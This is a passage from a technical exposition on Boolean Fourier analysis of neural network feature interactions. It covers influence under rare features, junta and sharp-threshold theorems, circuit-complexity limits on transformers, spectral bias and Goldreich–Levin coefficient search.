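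The influence of a feature is again the total weight of the sets that contain it. For outputs of ±1, this equals 4p(1 − p) times the probability that flipping the feature changes the output. *Concentration on the Boolean hypercube via pathwise stochastic analysis* (2019) uses this convention. *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences* (Hatami, 2010) instead uses the probability that redrawing the feature at random changes the output, which is half as large.

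Each feature's influence is at most 4p, so for any network the total influence is at most four times the average number of active features. With ten active on average, it is at most 40. Rare activity can move a function's weight to much lower orders. The parity of n features has all its weight at order n when each feature is on with probability 1/2. When that probability is 1/n, the weight at each order approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 4, so about 98% of it lies at orders up to 8, even with a million features.

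### The AND of two rare features

With outputs 1 and 0, the AND of two features is z₁z₂. Substituting zᵢ = p + √(p(1 − p)) · φᵢ gives

z₁z₂ = p² + p√(p(1 − p)) · (φ₁ + φ₂) + p(1 − p) · φ₁φ₂.

Each single feature has weight p³(1 − p), and the pair has weight p²(1 − p)². The variance is the sum of all three weights, p²(1 − p²), so the pair accounts for a fraction (1 − p)/(1 + p) of it.

| p | Variance of the AND | Share on single features | Share on the pair |
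|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2% | 98% |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The AND of two features is almost purely an interaction when both are rarely active. If one is on, the other is nearly always off, so the single features explain almost none of the AND, whereas they explain most of it when the features are fair coins.

An interaction between rarely active features also has little effect on R². Take a score that adds 1 for each of a thousand features and one more point when features 1 and 2 are both on. At p = 0.01, a list of the thousand single features has an R² of 0.99999. But in the one context in 10,000 where features 1 and 2 are both on, the list is wrong by about one point, as much as a feature contributes on its own. ANDs of more features are active even less often, so a list can have a high R² and still miss exceptions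 that depend on them, as the section on rare inputs explains.

### Why the junta theorems weaken

The junta theorems rely on hypercontractivity, which is weaker when features are rarely active, because a single rare feature is already a low-order function that is large only on rare settings. The average of φᵢ⁴ is p²/(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/p, which is 1 at p = 1/2 and 98 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, a product of k different features therefore has an average fourth power of 98^k and an average square of 1, so the constant 9^k in the fourth-power inequality must rise to at least 98^k. For triples, this is about 940,000 instead of 729.

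This loss carries over to Friedgut's junta theorem. Its bound on the number of inputs becomes a power of 1/p, with an exponent proportional to the total influence divided by the error. Keller and Lifshitz (2018), in *Approximation of Biased Boolean Functions of Small Total Influence by DNF's*, note that the theorem extends easily to small p but becomes much less informative. When 1/p is about as large as the number of features, the bound usually exceeds that number.

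The OR is a counterexample to any bound that ignores p, so a better proof wouldn't help. Hatami uses it with n features that are each on with probability 1/n. For n = 100, flipping a feature changes the output only if the other 99 are off, which has probability 0.37. Each influence is 0.015 and the total is 1.46. Suppose we look at only m of the features. If one of them is on, the answer is "yes". If they are all off, we guess "no", which is wrong whenever one of the others is on. The error is therefore 0.99^m − 0.99¹⁰⁰, and reducing it to 10% requires 76 of the 100 features. With 10,000 features, each on once in 10,000 contexts, the total influence is still about 1.47, but reducing the error to 10% requires about 7,600 features.

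Case-by-case explanations also get longer when features are rarely active. If each feature is on with probability 1/2, checking features in order until one is on takes 2 steps on average. With 100 features that are each on with probability 0.01, it takes about 63 steps, by a formula in O'Donnell's book.

A list of interactions does badly for a different reason, which is that it needs too many terms. Single features account for 58% of the OR's variance, pairs for 29% and triples for 10%, so most of the variance is at low order. But all sets of the same order have equal coefficients, so reaching an R² of 0.97 takes all 166,750 singles, pairs and triples.

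### Small sets of triggers

The OR belongs to a large family of functions with low total influence. Another of O'Donnell's exercises shows that if each AND in an OR of ANDs has at most w features, the total influence is at most 4w for every p, however many ANDs there are. A filter that blocks messages matching any of a million short patterns is therefore in this family, and the natural list for it is the list of patterns.

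Mathematicians studying thresholds came close to a converse. A decision is monotone if switching a feature on never changes "yes" to "no". Raising p for all features at once then raises the probability of "yes", and Margulis and Russo showed that the slope of this rise is the sum of the flip probabilities. Low total influence therefore means a gradual rise, called a coarse threshold. For the OR of 100 features, p must increase more than twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2.3%, to take the probability of "yes" from 10% to 90%. For a majority vote of 101 features, p must increase by only about a quarter, from 44% to 56%.

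In 1999 Friedgut showed that every graph property with a coarse threshold is close to the property of containing at least one pattern from a list of small patterns, such as a triangle. The features here are the possible connections between points. We would like a similar list for a network, but Friedgut's proof only works for properties that stay the same when the points are renamed, and a network's features have no such symmetry.

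In an appendix to Friedgut's paper, Bourgain dropped the symmetry assumption and proved a weaker conclusion. Let K be p times the sum of the flip probabilities. If a monotone decision is neither nearly always "yes" nor nearly always "no", some set of at most a constant times K features raises the probability of "yes" by at least e^(−O(K²)) when all of them are on. For the OR, any single feature is such a set, since turning it on raises the probability from 63% to 100%. *On Sharp Thresholds of Monotone Properties* (Bal, 2013) gives a version of the main step that works for independent inputs of any kind.

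*Hypercontractivity for global functions and sharp thresholds* (Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) improves the rise to e^(−O(K)), which is the best possible form. It also covers decisions that are almost always "no". Suppose K is at least 1 and, averaged over the contexts where a monotone decision is "yes", fewer than K active features would each change it to "no" if switched off. Then some set of at most CK features makes "yes" happen with probability at least e^(−CK) when they are all on, where C is an unspecified constant. The guarantee is the same whether "yes" occurs in one context in a thousand or one in a billion. However, it covers only one set of triggers, and a complete list would need all of them.

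Keevash and colleagues call a function global if no small set of features controls it, and these proofs restore hypercontractivity for such functions. The test for whether a function f is global uses the generalised influence of each set S, which is the average square of the on/off difference for S. For a pair, this is the four-part difference. If no set's generalised influence exceeds β times the average of f², then after a fixed amount of noise is applied to f, the average fourth power of the result is at most β times the square of the average of f². The constant no longer depends on p.

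Checking features one at a time can miss interactions between rarely active features. Suppose f is the sum of 50,000 separate ANDs, z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ + …, with p = 0.001. The generalised influence of a single feature is only 0.02 times the average of f², but the generalised influence of two features in the same AND is 19 times that average. A search that dropped every feature with little influence of its own would lose all the pairs.

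### Functions that depend on few features at a time

The OR of 100 rare features depends on all of them, but in a typical context only one or two are on. Hatami's pseudo-juntas make this precise. A pseudo-junta has a collection of tests, each depending on some set of features. In a given context, the features whose values matter are those in the sets whose tests pass, and the average number of such features must be at most k. For the OR, each feature has its own test, which passes when the feature is on, so the average number is np = 1. The explanation also includes the fact that every other test failed, but this adds little if the network's active features are already available as a short list.

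Hatami proves that every decision with low total influence is close to a pseudo-junta, with a bound on k that depends on neither n nor p. The converse is easy, since a pseudo-junta's total influence is at most 2k in Hatami's convention. So this is the right general form for a list, one that gives the tests and then the output for each combination of features that pass. Unfortunately, the bound on k is

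e^(10¹⁰ · ⌈I⌉²/ε²),

where ⌈I⌉ is the total influence rounded up. For a total influence of 1 and an error of 10%, the exponent is a trillion.

For monotone decisions, Hatami also strengthens Bourgain's conclusion by showing that switching on a bounded number of features can bring the probability of "yes" as close to 1 as desired. This can fail without monotonicity. For example, the parity of n features, each on with probability 1/n, is a pseudo-junta with k = 1, but after we fix any small set of features, the less likely answer still has a probability of about 43%.

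In *Low degree almost Boolean functions are sparse juntas*, Dinur, Filmus and Harsha (2017) get a much more explicit list from a stronger assumption. They start from the fact that when features are rare, a decision with nearly all its weight on single inputs no longer has to follow just one of them. For example, the sum of 1,000 features that are each on once in 10,000 contexts is 0 or 1 in 99.5% of contexts, so it is almost a yes/no function of degree 1, yet it depends equally on all 1,000 features.

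Their theorem covers any decision with at most ε of its weight above order d. Such a decision is within an average squared error of O(ε) of a sparse junta, which is a sum of ANDs (a Möbius expansion) with three properties:

- Each AND has at most d features.
- The coefficients come from a finite set of values that depends only on d.
- For any set of features, at most (c/p)^r of the ANDs consist of that set plus r others, where c is a constant.

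If c were 1 and p were 0.01, the list could contain at most 100 single features, 10,000 pairs and a million triples, even in a network with a million features, which has about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ possible triples. An AND of r features is on with probability p^r, so on average at most about one listed AND of each order is on at a time.

The assumption is restrictive, because Dinur, Filmus and Harsha also show that a decision satisfying it gives the same answer in all but a small share of contexts, at most O(ε^C + p) for some constant C that depends on d. The OR that is "yes" 63% of the time therefore can't satisfy it with a tiny ε. Because ε is an absolute error, the theorem guarantees a good R² only when ε is well below the decision's variance.

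The proof works by choosing each feature with probability 2p, switching the rest off, and setting the chosen ones by fair coins. Each feature is then on with probability p, as required, but the function of the chosen features can be studied with the fair-coin theorems, so the proof doesn't need p-biased hypercontractivity. Repeating this for many choices of features gives many small lists, and each coefficient in the final list is the value that appears most often in them. The same method is useful in experiments. With a thousand features at p = 0.01, each round is a fair-coin problem on about 20 features.

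### When features are correlated

All of this assumes that features are independent, and a network's features generally aren't. A feature for French text and a feature for accented letters, for example, would often be on together. Suppose two features are each on 1% of the time, and each is on half the time when the other is. They are then on together in one context in 200, compared with one in 10,000 if they were independent. The best weighted sum of the two features explains 67% of the variance of their AND, compared with 2% under independence. The share left to the interaction therefore drops from 98% to 33%, although each feature is as rare as before.

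The products φ^S are also correlated now, so their weights no longer add up to the variance, and a coefficient no longer measures how much its term adds to R². An experimenter can make the features independent by switching each one on at random at its usual rate. The theorems then apply exactly, but many of the resulting combinations would never occur in real text.

Researchers have extended parts of the theory to other distributions. *Sharp Hypercontractivity for Global Functions* (Keller, Lifshitz and Marcus, 2023) proves a sharper inequality for independent inputs with any finite number of values, and describes later work that extends it to random permutations, whose entries depend on each other. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Girish, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) considers slices, where exactly pn of the n features are on. This resembles a sparse autoencoder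 that always keeps the same number of features active.

They show that the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture for fair coins is equivalent to its versions for p-biased inputs and for slices, at every fixed p. Turturean has proved the fair-coin version, so all of them are now theorems. The equivalence also covers features with different probabilities, as long as these stay away from 0 and 1. To get from fair coins to rare features, they replace each feature with a function of several fair bits that is on with nearly the same probability. This multiplies the degree by the number of bits, which grows in proportion to 1/p in their bound, so the guaranteed influence shrinks by a power of p.

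Features on a slice are only weakly correlated. Girish and colleagues pair each slice setting with one whose features are independent, so that each feature differs between the two with probability at most 4/√(pn), for p up to 1/2. At p = 0.01, this bound is 4% for a million features, but for a thousand it is more than 1 and therefore uninformative. None of these results covers clusters of features that tend to be on together, like those for French text and accented letters.

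One bound on total influence holds for any distribution, even if the features are correlated. The certificate argument for the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem showed that, for a degree-d function, the absolute changes from flipping each feature on its own add up to at most 4d² at every setting. Girish and colleagues point out that when outputs lie between 0 and 1, total influence, measured by squared changes without any factor of p, is therefore also at most 4d² on average. At degree 3 the limit is 36, so in any context at most 72 features could each change the output by a half or more. However, f must stay between 0 and 1 at every setting, including those with half the features on, which no real context produces.

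## Whether neural networks should be expected to have low-order interactions

The guarantees so far all start from an assumption about the function, such as low degree, low total influence or little weight on high orders. A large enough network can compute any function of on/off inputs, including parity, so the assumption can fail. There are two arguments that it usually holds. The first is that some network designs can't compute functions with a lot of high-order weight, or can only do so with very finely tuned parameters. The second is that training tends to find low-order interactions before high-order ones. These arguments support a tendency towards low orders, but they don't give an order at which a list can safely stop.

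### Circuits of ANDs and ORs

The architecture argument goes back to a theorem about digital circuits. Take a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates in which each gate can have any number of inputs. Its size m is the number of gates, and its depth d is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. In 1993 Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that the circuit's weight at order k and above is at most m · 2^(−c·k^(1/d)) for some constant c. Tal (2014), in *Tight Bounds on The Fourier Spectrum of AC0*, improved the bound to

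2 · 2^(−k / (C · (log₂ m)^(d−1))),

where C depends only on the depth. This falls exponentially in k itself, whereas majority's tail falls only as 0.51/√k.

The proof fixes most of the inputs at random, which makes the circuit much simpler. Håstad's switching lemma applies to an OR of ANDs, each with at most t inputs. Suppose we leave each input free with probability p and set the others by fair coin flips. *Tree tribes and lower bounds for switching lemmas* (2017) states the lemma as an upper bound of (5pt)^s on the probability that a decision tree for the remaining function needs more than s questions. This bound doesn't depend on the number of ANDs.

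A tree of depth at most s has degree at most s, so the simplified function usually has low degree. When the function is simplified, a set of k inputs keeps about pk free members, and if pk is a whole number, it keeps at least pk of them at least half the time. The original function's weight at order k and above is therefore at most twice the simplified function's average weight at order pk and above.

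For example, let t = 3 and p = 1/60, so that 5pt = 1/4. The tree needs more than five questions with probability at most 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. An OR of three-input ANDs therefore has at most 0.2% of its weight at order 360 and above, however many ANDs it has. At order 720 and above, the limit is about one part in 2 million. The function's total influence is at most 12, but that bound alone gives weaker limits of 3.3% and 1.7%.

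Each round of randomly fixing inputs removes one layer from a deeper circuit, as *Separating Circuits* (2021) illustrates. A shallow decision tree can be rewritten as either an OR of small ANDs or an AND of small ORs. One of these forms matches the gates above, so two layers merge into one and the next round can begin. Linial, Mansour and Nisan made p small enough for failures to be negligible in every round, so each layer contributed a factor to their bound that depended on the permitted error. Tal uses a later lemma of Håstad's, in which p doesn't depend on the error. If the simplification fails, fixing a few more inputs, the same ones for every gate, usually repairs it. These extra inputs add to the order instead of multiplying it.

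Both bounds have explicit constants, which *On (not) computing the Mobius function using bounded depth circuits* (2011) gives for the 1993 theorem. For a circuit of 1,000 gates, these are the orders beyond which at most a tenth of the weight can lie:

| Depth | 1993 bound | Tal's bound | 1993 bound, constants set to 1 | Tal's bound, constants set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82,000 | 990,000 | 177 | 43 |
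| 3 | 23 million | 2.8 billion | 2,350 | 429 |

Tal's theorem is sharper, but its proven constants are larger, so it gives a weaker guarantee at this accuracy. Neither guarantee is useful for a function with a thousand inputs. *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* gives Boppana's bound on total influence as a constant times (log m)^(d−1), which depends on size m and depth d in the same way as Tal's bound. Tal also bounds the number of interactions needed, but with every constant set to 1, that bound is 2¹¹⁰ terms for 1,000 gates, depth 2 and an error of a tenth.

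### Which transformers these circuits cover

Most current language models are transformers. Their attention heads score each position in a text and combine the positions' contents according to the scores. Theorists often study an idealised version, unique hard attention, in which a head copies only the contents of the highest-scoring position.

We can turn a transformer of this kind, with a fixed number of layers, into a circuit whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the text. Each head adds information from just one position, so the number of possible states at a position grows only polynomially with the text's length. A head copies from position 7 if position 7 has a certain state and no other position has a state with a higher score, and we can write that condition with ANDs, ORs and NOTs. The theorem of Linial, Mansour and Nisan therefore applies, and these transformers can't compute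 the parity of long inputs. Hahn and Rofin (2024) cite several proofs of this in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*

Even here, the theorem gives no useful limit for a deep model. Suppose each of 32 transformer layers needs only two layers of gates, so d = 64, and the whole circuit has m = 10⁶ gates. Then (log₂ m)^(d−1) is about 10⁸², far more than the number of inputs.

Real transformers use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. If a head gives n bits equal weight, it outputs the fraction that are on, and comparing this with a half gives the majority. Small, shallow circuits of ANDs and ORs can't approximate majority. Tal shows that a circuit of size m and depth d agrees with it on at most a fraction 1/2 + O((log m)^(d−1))/√n of settings of the bits, provided m isn't too large.

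Theorists therefore place softmax transformers in larger classes, such as circuits that also have majority gates. Hahn and Rofin point out that these circuits compute parity easily. One layer of gates can check, for every j, whether at least j inputs are on. The next layer finds the exact number, and a final gate checks whether it is odd. This small circuit has all its nonconstant weight at order n, so no theorem like Linial, Mansour and Nisan's can hold for the larger class.

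In 2022, Chiang and Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes parity, which proves that transformers can compute it. Their membership of a class that contains parity doesn't prove this. According to Hahn and Rofin, Chiang and Cholak also found that training couldn't reach the hand-built solution in practice.

### High total influence needs fragile parameters

Hahn and Rofin explain why such solutions are hard to reach. Flipping one of n inputs changes an average by only about 1/n, but parity requires the flip to reverse the output. Layer normalisation, a standard step that divides a position's activity by its standard deviation, can magnify the small change if that standard deviation is tiny. A slight change to the parameters can then greatly alter the magnification, and therefore the output.

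Their main theorem concerns a transformer with outputs ±1. Add a small random change to its parameters, let the input length n grow without limit, and only then let the change shrink to zero. The average squared change in the output is at least

the limit of I(f)/n,

minus a term that is tiny for wide networks. For parity, I(f) = n, so the limit is 1. That is the same error as always outputting 0. In other words, however small the change to the parameters, it ruins the answer on long enough inputs. For majority, I(f)/n is about 0.8/√n, which shrinks to zero, so the theorem says nothing.

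I(f) is the average order of the interactions, counting the constant as order 0. The theorem therefore penalises only functions whose average order grows in proportion to n. With a thousand inputs, an average order of 20 is far too high for a practical list, but it gives a value of only 0.02.

To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to compute parity, majority, the first bit, and the average of the bits on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. After training, they measured sharpness by adding random noise to the parameters and seeing how much the outputs changed. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity, but for the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. During training on the parity of 25 bits, the loss dropped suddenly at the same time as the sharpness jumped.

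Hahn and Rofin also tested whether sharpness matters when a network has to fill in missing data. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to random ten-bit functions. The learned functions had lower total influence than the originals. The researchers then trained new transformers on all 1,024 outputs of each original and learned function, and those trained on the learned functions again had lower sharpness. This is good evidence that total influence and sharpness are related, although the experiment used only ten bits and the theorem is about very long inputs. The theorem also assumes that every position can attend to every other, whereas positions in most current language models can only attend to earlier ones.

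A newer theorem in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) concerns the input settings at which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. If a function has too few of these settings on long inputs, the set of transformer parameters that compute it has zero volume, so random initialization almost surely misses it. Parity has no such settings, but neither does the function that copies the first bit, whose only interaction has order 1. The theorem does not rule out the AND of two inputs, because no single flip changes the output when both are off. It therefore rules out some functions with only low-order interactions and not others.

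Hahn and Rofin's experiments show that transformers learn to copy the first bit in practice, so the length at which the theorem takes effect matters. For inputs of length N, the theorem requires at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) of these settings, where D is the network's width and L its number of layers. LLaMA 7B, an older language model, has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, which makes this minimum about N⁵⁹. Below about 535 inputs, N⁵⁹ is more than the total number of settings, so even a constant function would fail the requirement, and the theorem can only take effect at greater lengths.

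Kövér and colleagues also treat the version of layer normalisation used in practice, which adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They prove that, with this version, no fixed transformer can compute any nonconstant yes/no function at every input length while keeping its output a fixed distance from the cutoff. The proof applies even to majority, which they found transformers reliably learn at the lengths they tried. We can infer little from such results about the interactions in a network with a limited number of inputs.

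### Writing out intermediate steps

A transformer can avoid the difficulty with parity by writing down the running parities y₁, y₂, … from the section on choosing the inputs. Each new value is the product of one input and the previous value, so every step has a single interaction of order 2.

Hahn and Rofin prove a more general version for any process that has a fixed set of possible states and updates its state after reading each input symbol. If a transformer writes out every state, the total influence at each step is at most a constant, however long the input. In their experiment with parity, sharpness stayed low even for inputs of around 300 bits.

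Current language models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the limits on sensitivity apply to each step separately, not to the whole process. The list of interactions for the next step can be short and low-order if we treat the earlier steps as inputs. But if we mask words in the prompt and let the model write new steps each time, the final answer can contain an interaction among all the words. The short lists for single steps are still correct, but predicting the answer from the prompt requires multiplying them out, as with the stacked bilinear layers.

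Older recurrent networks do something similar without writing anything down. They read the inputs in sequence and carry a summary from each position to the next, so they can update a running parity. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) found in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* that LSTMs, a common recurrent design, easily learned the parity of 40 bits, while transformers struggled.

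### Which interactions training finds first

The training argument is easiest to state for very wide networks whose parameters hardly move during training. Such a network behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters, and a kernel K(x, y) describes how much a training step on input x changes the output on input y. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) analyzes this kernel for ±1 inputs. In a standard fully connected network, K depends only on the number of coordinates on which x and y agree. By symmetry, every product x^S is an eigenfunction of K, and its eigenvalue μ depends only on the order of S.

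The eigenvalue acts as a learning speed. If we train on all settings at once, the error in the coefficient of S shrinks as e^(−μt) with training time t. For order k and large n, Yang and Salman show that μ is about aₖ/nᵏ, where aₖ depends on the architecture but not on n. With a thousand inputs, each extra input in a set therefore makes its interaction roughly a thousand times slower to learn. (Researchers call the general preference for simple components spectral bias.)

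The slowdown applies to each interaction separately, and there are many more interactions at higher orders. The number of sets of k inputs is about nᵏ/k!, which cancels the nᵏ in the eigenvalue. In an untrained network, the total weight at order 3 therefore needn't shrink as inputs are added, because it can spread over more triples. A low-order bias of this kind doesn't guarantee a small tail.

Not all networks have a strong bias toward low-order interactions. Yang and Salman prove that eigenvalues never increase from one odd order to the next, or from one even order to the next. But in deep networks with an S-shaped activation function and large random weights, the eigenvalues are nearly equal. An untrained network of this kind behaves like a random function, whose average order is n/2.

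Bhattamishra and colleagues looked for a similar bias in transformers. They drew random parameters for transformers and LSTMs, mostly with 20-bit inputs, and estimated the total influence of the function each network computed. Transformers were far more likely than LSTMs to compute functions with low total influence when parameters were drawn uniformly from −10 to 10. Both architectures computed functions with low total influence when parameters were drawn from the usual starting distributions, though the total influence was still lower for transformers.

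They then trained both designs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Total influence rose during training in both, but it was much lower in the transformers once the networks had fitted all the labels. The labels had no pattern, so the difference must come from how the networks labelled the strings they weren't trained on. On real movie reviews, sensitivity also rose during training, but transformers didn't consistently learn less sensitive functions. Their bias toward low sensitivity on artificial data may therefore not carry over to language.

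Some later evidence goes beyond on/off inputs. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites work by Vasudeva and colleagues in which lower sensitivity was correlated with better robustness and with solutions that changed less when the parameters changed. This correlation supports Hahn and Rofin's account but doesn't establish a limit on the order of a network's interactions.

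### Noisy and incomplete training data

Errors in the training data can remove interactions even if training works perfectly. Suppose each input is flipped with probability p after the correct label has been chosen. This multiplies each order-k interaction by (1 − 2p)ᵏ, as with the noisy votes earlier. The best yes/no prediction from the noisy inputs is the sign of the resulting function (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Trapped by simplicity*).

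For the AND of two inputs, with p = 0.32, the remaining function is

−0.5 + 0.18x₁ + 0.18x₂ + 0.065x₁x₂.

This is negative at all four settings, so the best prediction is always "no". A network that learns this prediction has no interactions, although the task has three. Parity, however, has only one term. Noise shrinks that term but doesn't change its sign, so the best prediction is still parity.

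Peters and colleagues trained transformers on noisy versions of 3,200 random functions that each depended on five to eight inputs. The networks did nearly as well as possible on noisy data, but usually failed on clean data. In every case, the best predictor for noisy data had no more total influence than the original function, which explains part of the failure even if the networks have no bias toward simpler functions. To isolate that bias, they built a task in which a simpler function was about as accurate on noisy data as the original. Transformers learned the simpler function. Adding a reward for high total influence let them learn the original, but only in a narrow range of reward sizes. Real data may rarely be as noisy as the data in these tests.

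Incomplete data have a similar effect. Suppose the correct answer is x₁x₂x₃, but x₁ is on in every training example. Then x₂x₃ fits the data equally well, and a bias towards low orders favours it. In the kernel picture, the two interactions share the coefficient in proportion to their eigenvalues. With a thousand inputs, x₂x₃ gets roughly 99.9% of it, so the network gives the wrong answer whenever x₁ is off.

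Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied this preference for the function with the least high-order weight among those that fit the data. According to Hahn and Rofin, Abbe and colleagues proved it for two simplified kinds of network and tested it in transformers on three example functions. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the lowest-order function ignores every input that never varied in training. Replacing those inputs with their constant training values still fits the data and removes them from every interaction. A network with low-order interactions can therefore have missed part of the task. A complete list of its interactions would reproduce its mistakes but wouldn't reveal what was missing from the training data.

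### Staircases

The kernel picture treats every interaction as a separate problem, but real networks can use what they have already learned. Consider the staircase

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

A network can learn a high-order interaction one variable at a time, starting with x₁, then adding x₂, then x₃, and so on. Butler and colleagues cite work by Abbe and others on networks that learn this way.

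Lower-order terms can make it much quicker to find a higher-order one. With a thousand inputs, finding an isolated triple means searching 166,167,000 possible sets. Finding x₁, then x₁x₂, then x₁x₂x₃ means considering only 1,000, 999 and 998 additions. These counts are for a step-by-step search and aren't numbers of training steps. A function's leap is the largest number of new inputs that any step must add. The staircase has leap 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, and an isolated parity of k inputs has leap k. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that gradient-based methods need at least n^Ω(k) computational steps to learn such a parity.

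A long staircase can therefore reach high orders without a difficult step. With twenty terms of equal size, half the variance lies above order 10. Searching every set up to order 10 would take a long time and still give an R² of only 0.5, whereas adding one input at a time to the interactions already found would find all twenty. This is one reason to look for hierarchies. Butler and colleagues found them in two trained models, as the section on measurements describes.

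### Networks that learn isolated interactions

Some networks learn interactions that have no lower-order terms to build on. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on the parity of four unknown bits in 40-bit strings. There are 91,390 possible sets of four, and no single bit, pair or triple carries any information about the answer. The transformers learned the rule from as few as 2,500 examples. With 30,000 examples, they also learned it when 5% to 20% of the labels were wrong. LSTMs memorised the training data and did no better than guessing on new strings.

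The transformers' success depended on the number of possible sets of bits as well as the order. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested every function of three bits among 50, where there are 19,600 possible triples, and transformers learned them all even when 10% of the labels were wrong. For functions of five bits among 100, where there are 75 million possible sets, the researchers couldn't get good results. They suggest that a bias toward low-sensitivity functions may be related to the successes but doesn't directly explain them.

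These experiments used small networks trained on artificial functions, so we can't infer from them how often isolated high-order interactions occur in a large language model, whose training text contains many simpler patterns to build on. The results support searching low orders first and then extending the interactions already found, but they don't justify stopping when the search finds nothing more. For example, Hahn and Rofin averaged training curves over 39 networks that had learned the parity of 25 bits, and a search through order 24 would find almost nothing in any of them.

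## Finding the interactions when any input can be tried

A search can find the parity of 25 bits in about 50 steps if it has query access, meaning it can run the network on any setting of its inputs. Anyone who can mask a network's inputs has query access, though Bshouty and Feldman (2002) point out in *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries* that learning problems often don't allow it.

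The coefficient f̂(S) is the average of f(x) · x^S, so we can easily estimate it by running the network on m random settings and averaging this product. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, the standard error is at most 1/√m, so 10,000 runs give the coefficient to within about 0.01, whatever the order of S. We can use the same runs to estimate every other coefficient. But there are 2ⁿ of them, and a huge number of the estimates would look large by chance.

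### Splitting the sets into buckets

Goldreich and Levin solved this search problem in 1989 for use in cryptography, and Kushilevitz and Mansour applied the solution to learning in 1991. Rubinfeld and Peng (2026), in *Randomness and Computation*, present the algorithm as a tree search. All 2ⁿ sets start in one bucket. We split the bucket according to whether a set contains input 1, then split each half according to input 2, and so on. After k rounds of splitting, the sets in a bucket all have the same members among the first k inputs. After n rounds, each bucket holds one set.

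A bucket's weight is the total weight of the sets in it. Suppose we want every coefficient of size θ or more. A bucket containing one has weight at least θ², so we can discard any lighter bucket. Buckets at the same level don't overlap, and their weights add up to at most 1 when the function's outputs are between −1 and 1, so at most 1/θ² of them can have weight θ² or more. For θ = 0.1, that is at most 100 buckets per level, however many inputs the function has.

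Li, Bradley and colleagues (2015), in *SPRIGHT*, use a four-input example that works here too:

f = 2x₂ + 4x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

Its total weight is 4 + 16 + 1 + 1 = 22. With θ = 2, we discard buckets lighter than 4:

| Split on input | Members so far, with bucket weight | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none: 20; {1}: 2 | none |
| 2 | none: 0; {2}: 20 | {2} |
| 3 | {2}: 4; {2,3}: 16 | both |
| 4 | {2}: 4; {2,4}: 0; {2,3}: 16; {2,3,4}: 0 | {2} and {2,3} |

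The search correctly leaves out the two interactions of size 1, but would find them with θ = 1. An interaction's order doesn't affect the search. For a parity, one bucket at each level has all the weight, so searching over 25 inputs takes 50 weighings.

We can weigh a bucket without knowing its coefficients. Let A be the members that its sets share among the first k inputs. Draw a random setting x of the later inputs and two independent random settings y and y′ of the first k. Then run the network twice and compute

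f(y, x) · y^A · f(y′, x) · y′^A.

The average of this product is the bucket's weight. For a fixed x, averaging f(y, x) · y^A over y cancels every term from another bucket and leaves a function g(x) built from this bucket's coefficients alone. A single run gives only a noisy estimate of g(x), but the product of two independent estimates averages to g(x)². By Parseval, the average of g(x)² over x is the bucket's weight.

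In their test for redundant neurons, Reing and colleagues use the same technique to estimate a new neuron's total squared correlation with all products of the neurons already chosen.

To allow for estimation errors, Rubinfeld and Peng estimate the weight of each bucket to within θ²/4 and keep the bucket if the estimate is at least 3θ²/4. They then estimate the surviving coefficients to within θ/4 and keep those whose estimates have size at least 3θ/4. With high probability, the final list contains every coefficient of size θ or more and none of size below θ/2.

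This method needs many runs. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) gives the standard number as n/θ⁶ times a logarithm, which comes from n levels, 1/θ² buckets per level and 1/θ⁴ runs per bucket. Buckets at the same level can share runs, because A affects only the signs, and this reduces the number to about n/θ⁴. At θ = 0.1, getting a standard error of θ²/4 can still take 160,000 pairs of runs per level, or 320 million runs for a thousand inputs. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) quotes a version whose number of runs and computing time both grow as n log n, times an unspecified power of 1/θ.

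The required θ depends on L, the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients. Dropping every coefficient smaller than ε/L loses at most ε of the weight, because the squares of the dropped coefficients add up to at most (ε/L) · L. At most L²/ε coefficients remain, as *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees* shows. For a decision tree with m leaves and outputs between −1 and 1, L is at most m, since each leaf is an AND whose coefficients have absolute values adding up to 1. With ten leaves and an error of 0.1, θ is therefore 0.01 and at most 1,000 terms remain. Using θ = 0.01 takes 10,000 times as many runs as θ = 0.1.

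### Making coefficients collide

The Walsh–Hadamard transform, as engineers call it, calculates all 2ⁿ coefficients from all 2ⁿ outputs. If few coefficients are nonzero, a sparse version can find them from a small share of the outputs. *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013) describes a sparse version for exact outputs, and Li and colleagues extend the idea to noisy outputs.

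In the four-input example, leave inputs 1 and 2 on and try the four settings of inputs 3 and 4. The outputs are 8, 6, −4 and −2, and a transform of these four numbers gives

2 + 5x₃ + x₃x₄.

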